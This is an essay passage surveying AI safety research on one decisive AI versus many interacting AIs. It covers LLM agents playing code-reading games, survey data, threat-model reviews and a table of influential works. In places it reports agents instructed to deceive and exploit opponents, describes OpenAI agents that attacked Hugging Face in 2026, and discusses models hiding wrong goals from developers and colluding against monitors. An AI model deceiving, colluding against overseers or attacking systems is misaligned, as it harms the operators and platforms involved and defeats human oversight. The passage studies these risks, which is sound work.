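Researchers can now watch AI agents play the kind of game that Tennenholtz described. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand each other's strategies. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names from the code, and still right 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

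Those scores are well above the two-thirds needed in the earlier example and well below the 99 per cent. But the comparison is loose, because the programs were short and nobody had written them to fool a language model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs and play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. Afterwards, the agents saw their opponents' programs and could rewrite their own, ten times in all. The researchers repeated each match-up ten times. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid. A player gains a point for picking up a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one of its coins.

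Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score substantially more than their opponents. The cooperative agents wrote many countermeasures and did most of the direct imitation. Being able to read code seems to have helped agents defend themselves, which fits the theory, but it doesn't always lead to cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to settle into cooperation.

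All the agents in these matches ran on one model, Kimi-K2, and differed only in their instructions. The short programs they wrote were also readable, unlike the model itself. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether one neural network can verify another.

Large groups of agents can also cooperate outside such games, as METR reported in August 2026 after studying the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

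Cooperation among agents from one developer is weak evidence about how rival agents would behave. Copies of a model have the same training and usually the same task, so each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. This is close to Tennenholtz's original case, in which programs cooperate only if their code is identical, so adding a single comment to one of them ends the cooperation. Agents working on the same task may also have no conflict to resolve. An OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model with conflicting goals would have to learn each other's goals, agree on a compromise and trust each other to keep to it.

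Present models' failures to cooperate are also weak evidence. Yudkowsky says the commitments in item 35 are beyond human-level intelligences, so he would not expect these models to manage them.

### Telling the two views apart

Researchers could test Drexler's conditions. They could train models from several developers to pursue conflicting goals, rather than only giving them different instructions, and then put them in a situation where they would all gain by hiding something from a human overseer. Repeating the test with copies of a single model would show how much similarity matters. If only the copies collude, and they stop when the researchers limit their messages and memory, that would support Drexler. If unrelated models collude almost as often as the copies, and more capable models collude more, Yudkowsky's view would look much more likely.

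The experiment should include bargains that one side can gain by breaking after the other has done its part. Models that keep a promise only when they would gain nothing by breaking it haven't solved Culp's problem.

In another test, a model would be given the weights of a different model and try to predict that model's behavior in unfamiliar situations. A team of people with the best available tools would attempt the same task. If AIs became reliable at this while people did not, AIs could make agreements that people could not join. If people kept up, perhaps with help from AIs they had good reason to trust, item 34's main reason for excluding people would no longer apply.

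## How far the field turned towards many systems

Experiments on relations between AIs are rare because few people work on the subject. In its Shallow Review of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time researchers worked on theory and tools for aligning several AIs with each other in 2025, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering the insides of individual models.

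The field turned only partly towards many systems. By 2020, researchers no longer saw a single superintelligence as the obvious way for things to go wrong, but their detailed accounts of catastrophe, their daily research and AI companies' tests changed much less. This does not show that most of the field still expects one AI to run the world. Researchers can study single systems while expecting many, and companies test one model at a time for reasons that have little to do with whether one AI will take control.

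### What researchers believed in 2020

The best evidence on beliefs comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021). In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, and say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

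1. A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
2. Training accidentally teaches many AIs to seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
3. AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
4. People fight a war that AI has made much more dangerous.
5. Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

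The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, with 20 per cent for "other scenarios". So even among people who worked professionally on AI risk, the single hostile AI had no clear lead over the alternatives.

Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. For the single AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent, and every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. Few were sure of their answers. On a scale from 0 (picking numbers at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die), the median response was 2.

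Clarke and colleagues found that 69 per cent of their survey respondents had, since their first year in the field, lowered their estimate of how likely the single-AI scenario was. This is the most direct evidence of a turn, but they warn against reading too much into it. Respondents may have come to think that something else would happen first, without finding the scenario itself any less plausible.

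Suppose, for example, that a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe from a single hostile AI at 10 per cent and from everything else at 5 per cent. The single AI accounts for two thirds of the total risk. The researcher then reads about war, misuse and runaway competition, and raises "everything else" to 20 per cent. The single AI's share falls to one third, although the researcher is as worried about it as before.

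The answers also don't clearly separate scenarios with one AI from scenarios with many. War and misuse could involve any number of AIs, and a country might start a war because a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who expected one AI to take over slowly would have had to choose "other scenarios", because the first option required a quick rise to power.

In the notes to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, its authors regret labelling the single-AI scenario "Superintelligence", since Bostrom's book describes many others. A commenter also pointed out that the survey's definition of an AI catastrophe technically included a nuclear war that an aligned AI could have prevented if someone had built one in time. The authors acknowledged this and advised readers to treat the results as signposts.

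They also compared researchers' beliefs about the scenarios with the attention each had received. Apart from the single hostile AI, almost all the scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, which fits a turn beginning in about 2016. The hostile AI scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, though researchers considered it about as likely.

No later survey appears to have asked researchers directly whether they expect one decisive system or many, and the 2020 answers are getting old. Shallow Review's *Methodology* puts the growth of the field at around 20 per cent a year. At that rate, over the six years since the survey, the field would have grown by a factor of

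*1.2⁶ ≈ 3.0*

About two-thirds of today's researchers would then have joined after the survey, and more if some of the original group have left. The newcomers arrived when several companies were already selling similar chatbots, which might incline them to expect a world of many systems. But some will have come to the subject through *AI 2027* or MIRI's book, and nobody knows which influence was stronger.

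### Which dangers people wrote up

In November 2022, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team published *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a review of threat models, which are accounts of how a danger could lead to catastrophe. The review focused on popular writings in which the main problem is technical, so it left out most scenarios about war or misuse.

In eight of the ten accounts reviewed, the danger comes from misaligned power-seeking, meaning that an AI seeks power because its goals are not the ones its designers intended. In the other two, Critch's production web and the half of Christiano's "What failure looks like" about easily measured goals, the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

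The count of eight to two understates the turn, because most of the eight don't depend on there being one AI. One of them, the half of Christiano's post about influence-seeking AIs, involves a population of such systems in which one failure sets off others. Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, was concerned with what misaligned systems do in aggregate. Richard Ngo lists coordination with other AGIs among the ways a misaligned AGI could gain power.

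Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah mainly ask how training could produce a dangerous model, and their arguments would apply however many such models there were. Michael Cohen and colleagues analyse a single advanced agent that tampers with its own reward, and Cotra assumes a single model for simplicity. Soares is the only one of the eight who clearly forecasts that one system will threaten the whole world more or less alone.

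The eight accounts therefore agree much more on their unit of analysis than on a forecast. DeepMind's team made a similar point. They thought *all* realistic threat models would involve multiple AI systems, but put an account in the interaction category only if the interactions themselves caused the disaster. They also admitted they hadn't analysed that category much.

They classified the accounts by technical cause as well as by the route to catastrophe. In specification gaming, the AI learns the wrong behaviour because trainers reward it. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are right, but the AI pursues some other goal in a new situation. There were well-developed accounts of how either cause could lead to an AI that seeks power. For interactions between systems, the team found accounts based on specification gaming but none involving goal misgeneralisation, and invited someone to write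 one.

One such account might begin with several food companies training AIs to manage their stocks in normal years, when buying a little extra is harmless. In a bad harvest, each AI buys as much as it can, reacting to the others' purchases, and shops run out of food that the country still has. None of the AIs has power as a goal, and none would have caused a shortage alone. A convincing version would also have to explain why people couldn't step in and how a shortage grows into an existential catastrophe.

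The team then tried to agree on how misaligned AI would most likely cause a catastrophe, if it caused one. They settled on a model that learns to pursue the wrong goal, mostly while developers train it on human feedback, and then hides this from them. They thought Cotra's was the closest of the ten accounts. In a later comment, someone who appears to be one of the authors still endorsed both the classification and the consensus. The main addition the commenter could think of was another argument by Soares, about why honesty is hard to build into a capable AI, which is again a problem inside one system.

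Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment and Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks have since added a lot about interactions, so a similar review today would probably be less lopsided. But both came out in 2025, about nine years after the turn supposedly started.

### Where the research effort went

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best. Improving human feedback had 31 papers, and mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model functions from its internal parts) had 19. Multi-agent safety, which they defined as work on risks from interactions between AI systems, had none.

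The zero exaggerates the neglect, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. They counted a paper only if it appeared on a company's website, or if its first author worked there and its title contained certain safety terms. This excluded Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how well AIs cooperate in groups, as well as other work by DeepMind staff on norms and cooperation. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, though the team didn't describe its work in terms of safety. Senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area.

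A sample of 80 is also small. If multi-agent safety had made up 3 per cent of the companies' safety papers in the long run, the chance of finding none among 80 would be

*0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09*

That is unlikely but not astonishing. The count is good evidence that the companies published little on the subject under the heading of safety, but it does little to show that they published nothing useful.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is more recent and much broader than the earlier count of company papers. It covers papers and posts from the whole field between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025, with about 800 links sorted into research agendas. This edition is the first with a section called "Multi-agent first". The table shows some of its figures alongside those from the earlier count.

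| Topic | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 (of 80) | Outputs from the whole field, 2025 review (of about 800) | Estimated full-time researchers, 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 77 | 150–300 |
| Control | 0 | 22 | 5–50 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 24 | 20–25 |
| Unlearning | 2 | 18 | 10–50 |

For 2025, the interpretability row combines two agendas, reverse engineering and sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into simpler features). The multi-agent row combines the theory and the tools for aligning multiple AIs. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Control means getting useful work out of an AI safely even if it is misaligned.

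Arb counted differently in 2024 and 2025, so the rise from zero to 24 outputs on aligning multiple AIs doesn't show that multi-agent research grew sharply. Its reviewers included about 300 links in 2024 and about 800 in 2025, partly, they say, because they looked harder. They also reorganised their categories, so a new heading may contain some old work. The 2025 figures do show that the 24 outputs were about 3 per cent of the total, compared with nearly 10 per cent for the two interpretability agendas.

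The whole "Multi-agent first" section is larger, with 62 outputs in six agendas, or about 8 per cent of the total, but not all of it is about many AIs. Shallow Review's *Aligned to who?* agenda is about reflecting the different values of different people, which is just as much of a problem with only one AI. Its *Aligning what?* agenda does move away from the single agent, but it covers competing drives inside one AI as well as markets, cultures and institutions. Eight per cent is therefore too high a figure for research on many AIs, and 3 per cent may be too low.

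Other parts of the field use several AIs without studying a world that contains many. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In much of the research on control, a trusted model monitors a more capable one that its developer doesn't trust. Both methods depend on the AIs not colluding, so they need multi-agent research. But a single company runs all the AIs and decides what each can see, which isn't the case when rival companies' AIs interact.

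Arb's reviewers don't claim much precision. They spent about two hours on each entry and used language models for parts of the sorting. A reader who worked on one of the agendas found that the three paper titles listed for it were made up, although the links were correct. The staff estimates are rougher than the paper counts; the estimate for control, for example, is 5 to 50. Such errors could explain a gap of two or three papers, but they should not explain one as wide as that between multi-agent work and interpretability.

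### Why so much work stays with one model

Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* describes traditional AGI safety as focused on individual agents and idealised decision theory. The case it gives for changing this focus is that strategic AIs may first appear, or may already be appearing, among many other AIs. The 2025 papers it lists include work on an economy of AI agents, on how social conventions emerge in groups of language models, and on how competing for an audience affects models' behaviour.

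A researcher could agree with all of this and still have good reasons to study one model. If a hundred AIs end up sharing the world, somebody will have to align each of them. Researchers can also study a single model now, whereas the society of AIs that people worry about doesn't exist yet, and they may learn little about it from an experiment with ten chatbots.

AI companies also have less reason to work on failures that involve several companies' models. Delaney and colleagues looked at what a company gains from each kind of safety research. When several companies' models fail together, it may be unclear whom to blame, unlike when a single model fails, so a company's reputation suffers less and regulators find it harder to write a rule against the failure. Companies do have some commercial reason to work on the area, because customers will want agents that work well with other agents. But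 Delaney and colleagues didn't expect these incentives to grow much, and thought the area might progress slowly without outside money.

Like multi-agent safety, control had no company papers in the earlier count, but by 2025 it was an active agenda involving people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company can use control to protect itself from its own models, whereas it would have to share the benefits of multi-agent safety with its competitors. It also can't test how its agents behave with a rival's unreleased model unless the rival agrees.

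None of these reasons requires anyone to believe in a singleton, so the distribution of research is a poor guide to what researchers expect.

### Who pays for work on many systems

Funding for this work is hard to estimate because Shallow Review doesn't collate funding figures. It does list funders for the two agendas on aligning multiple AIs, including the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The last two also support a great deal of research on single models.

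Other funders also cover the subject. In *Safe multi-agent scenarios*, the Foresight Institute invites proposals on worlds in which AIs and people with conflicting goals must deal with each other, and warns of deception, collusion and concentrated power. The UK AI Security Institute supports a project in which the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, use the theory of incentives and information to design "rules of the game" around AI systems. Schmidt Sciences mentions settings with several agents in its research agenda.

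Researchers can now get grants for work on multi-agent safety. But without grant amounts, we can't tell whether funders have moved money to the topic or only added it to their calls for proposals. The estimate of 20 to 25 full-time researchers suggests that the sums were still modest in 2025.

### What companies test before a release

A plan published by Google DeepMind (2023) shows how companies have tended to organise safety testing, with each decision concerning a single model. Evaluators measure whether the model has dangerous abilities. The results help the developer decide whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, and how tightly to guard it. The developer also reports the results to regulators and other outsiders.

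The first versions of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, which date from 2023 and 2024, all set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. The companies tested new models against these thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also included the automation of AI research, which matters a great deal for whether one company pulls ahead. But these thresholds apply to what a model can do and don't measure how far behind the other companies are.

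A company tests its own model because it can retrain that model, delay it or refuse to sell it. It has no such power over everyone else's AIs. Testing one model at a time therefore doesn't imply that the company expects one model to dominate, any more than crash-testing one car at a time implies that a carmaker expects empty roads.

Google DeepMind researchers have sorted the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the way many people, organisations and AIs interact, so changing one of them wouldn't prevent the harm. The researchers' technical plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. This focus is reasonable if governments or other institutions take on the structural risks, but much less so if nobody does.

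Testing one model at a time can also fail on its own terms, because a company may run thousands of copies of that model together. Suppose that an agent working alone has a one in 1,000 chance of starting some forbidden scheme. A tester who runs it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the company then deploys 1,000 copies that act independently, the chance that at least one of them starts the scheme is

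*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

If copies of an AI can talk to each other and tend to join whatever another copy has started, a fault that is rare in one agent becomes common in the group. This worry is no longer only theoretical, since a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. In this case both the danger and the remedy lie within one company, so the developer can't use the excuse that it can't test other people's AIs.

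A company could respond to such an incident by strengthening the barriers around its agents, or by pausing work until it understood what had happened. Either could prevent a repeat without changing what the company measures before a release. A real change in practice would be to test large groups of agents together, with the tools and communication channels they will have once deployed, and to block a release if they fail. It is too early to tell whether the incidents of 2026 will make such tests a normal part of the companies' frameworks.

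### The pull of a single winner

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025) is more sceptical about the turn. It argues that most plausible scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years lean heavily towards one centre of power. In the hopeful scenarios, AI companies work closely with a government or come under its control, and in the bleak ones, a single AGI escapes. The author knew of few coherent descriptions of a decentralised future and asked readers to send more.

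The author works with the Foresight Institute, which funds such projects, so this is partly an advertisement. It still fairly describes the best-known scenarios of the time. Aschenbrenner had forecast a government project the year before, *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and MIRI's book followed in September. It is less fair to the rest of the literature, and the author acknowledges that the risks of a multipolar world are widely discussed.

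The two statements are compatible, because people have mostly discussed a world of many powers as something to avoid. Critch's production web and the account of gradual disempowerment both end badly. The essay calls for a rarer scenario in which a world of many AIs goes *well* and stays that way. It suggests starting with small pieces. One is software that gives each component access only to what its task requires, so that an attacker who breaks into one part can't control the rest. Another is a personal AI that seeks and negotiates deals for its owner. Such tools could be useful whichever view of the future turns out to be right.

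The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario with three close rivals answered the request only in part, because it still ended with a single enforcer.

Money also helps sustain the idea of a single winner. If the first company to build AGI could keep its lead forever and earn $100 trillion, even a 5 per cent chance of being first would be worth $5 trillion on average. If six companies end up with similar AIs and compete on price, much of the benefit goes to their customers, and the companies may earn ordinary profits. Investors who believe in one winner can therefore justify spending that would look reckless in a crowded market. Delay also seems intolerable to them, because a company that arrives six months late would lose everything, rather than perhaps some market share.

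When economists discuss wages, taxes and the ownership of capital after AGI, they tend to assume, often without saying so, that many owners and many AIs will trade under something like today's laws. Under a singleton, property would last only as long as the singleton respected it, and many of those questions would no longer matter. So the many-system view is more widespread than a count of alignment papers suggests, and some of the people who hold it have never taken part in the dispute.

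### Who or what decides, work by work

Prominent works since 2020 differ in who or what decides the outcome, and in whether the author stipulates that premise, argues for it or treats it as one case among several. The 17 works in the table were chosen as influential or representative, so their proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

In five of the works, a single AI and its copies decide the outcome. Gwern and Cotra assume this without arguing for it. The three works that argue for it all come from Yudkowsky and Soares, which suggests that the forecast of one decisive AI had become mainly MIRI's position, though many others still used a single AI to explain the danger.

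In another five texts, all from 2024 or later, the decisive party is a company, a state or a small group of people. By then, a writer who expected a single winner was at least as likely to have a government or a company in mind as an AI acting for itself. In six texts, several parties or nobody in particular decides the outcome, and four of those appeared in 2025 or 2026. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model allows for either a single winner or several.

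| Work | Who or what is decisive | How the premise enters |
|---|---|---|
| Critch, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021) | Competition among automated companies | Conditional: he leaves single-winner scenarios out |
| Gwern, the Clippy story (2022) | One AI and its copies | Stipulated |
| Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* (2022) | The first AI able to kill everyone | Argued |
| Soares, *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) | One team's AI after the sharp left turn | Argued, but briefly |
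| Cotra, *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) | One model, Alex, running as many copies | Stipulated |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (2024) | The country that leads in superintelligence | Argued |
| Kasirzadeh, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) | Many disruptions that build up | Conditional: one of two hypotheses |
| Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Economies, cultures and states that no longer need people | Argued |
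| Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) | Interactions between AIs | Stipulated, through the choice of subject |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | A state with a monopoly on superintelligence | Conditional: rivals may prevent it |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* (2025) | The leading American project, later a jointly designed AI | Argued |
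| Davidson and colleagues, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) | A few people with obedient AIs | Conditional |
| Davidson, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) | A country or bloc with most of the world's output | Conditional |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | One superintelligence | Argued on the book's website, stipulated in the Sable story |
| Tomašev and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) | A network of specialised AIs | Argued, with a single AGI left open |
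| AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) | Three bargaining AIs and the governments around them | Conditional: the race stays close |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, draft on the polarity problem | One AI or several, depending on attack, defence and lag times | Conditional |
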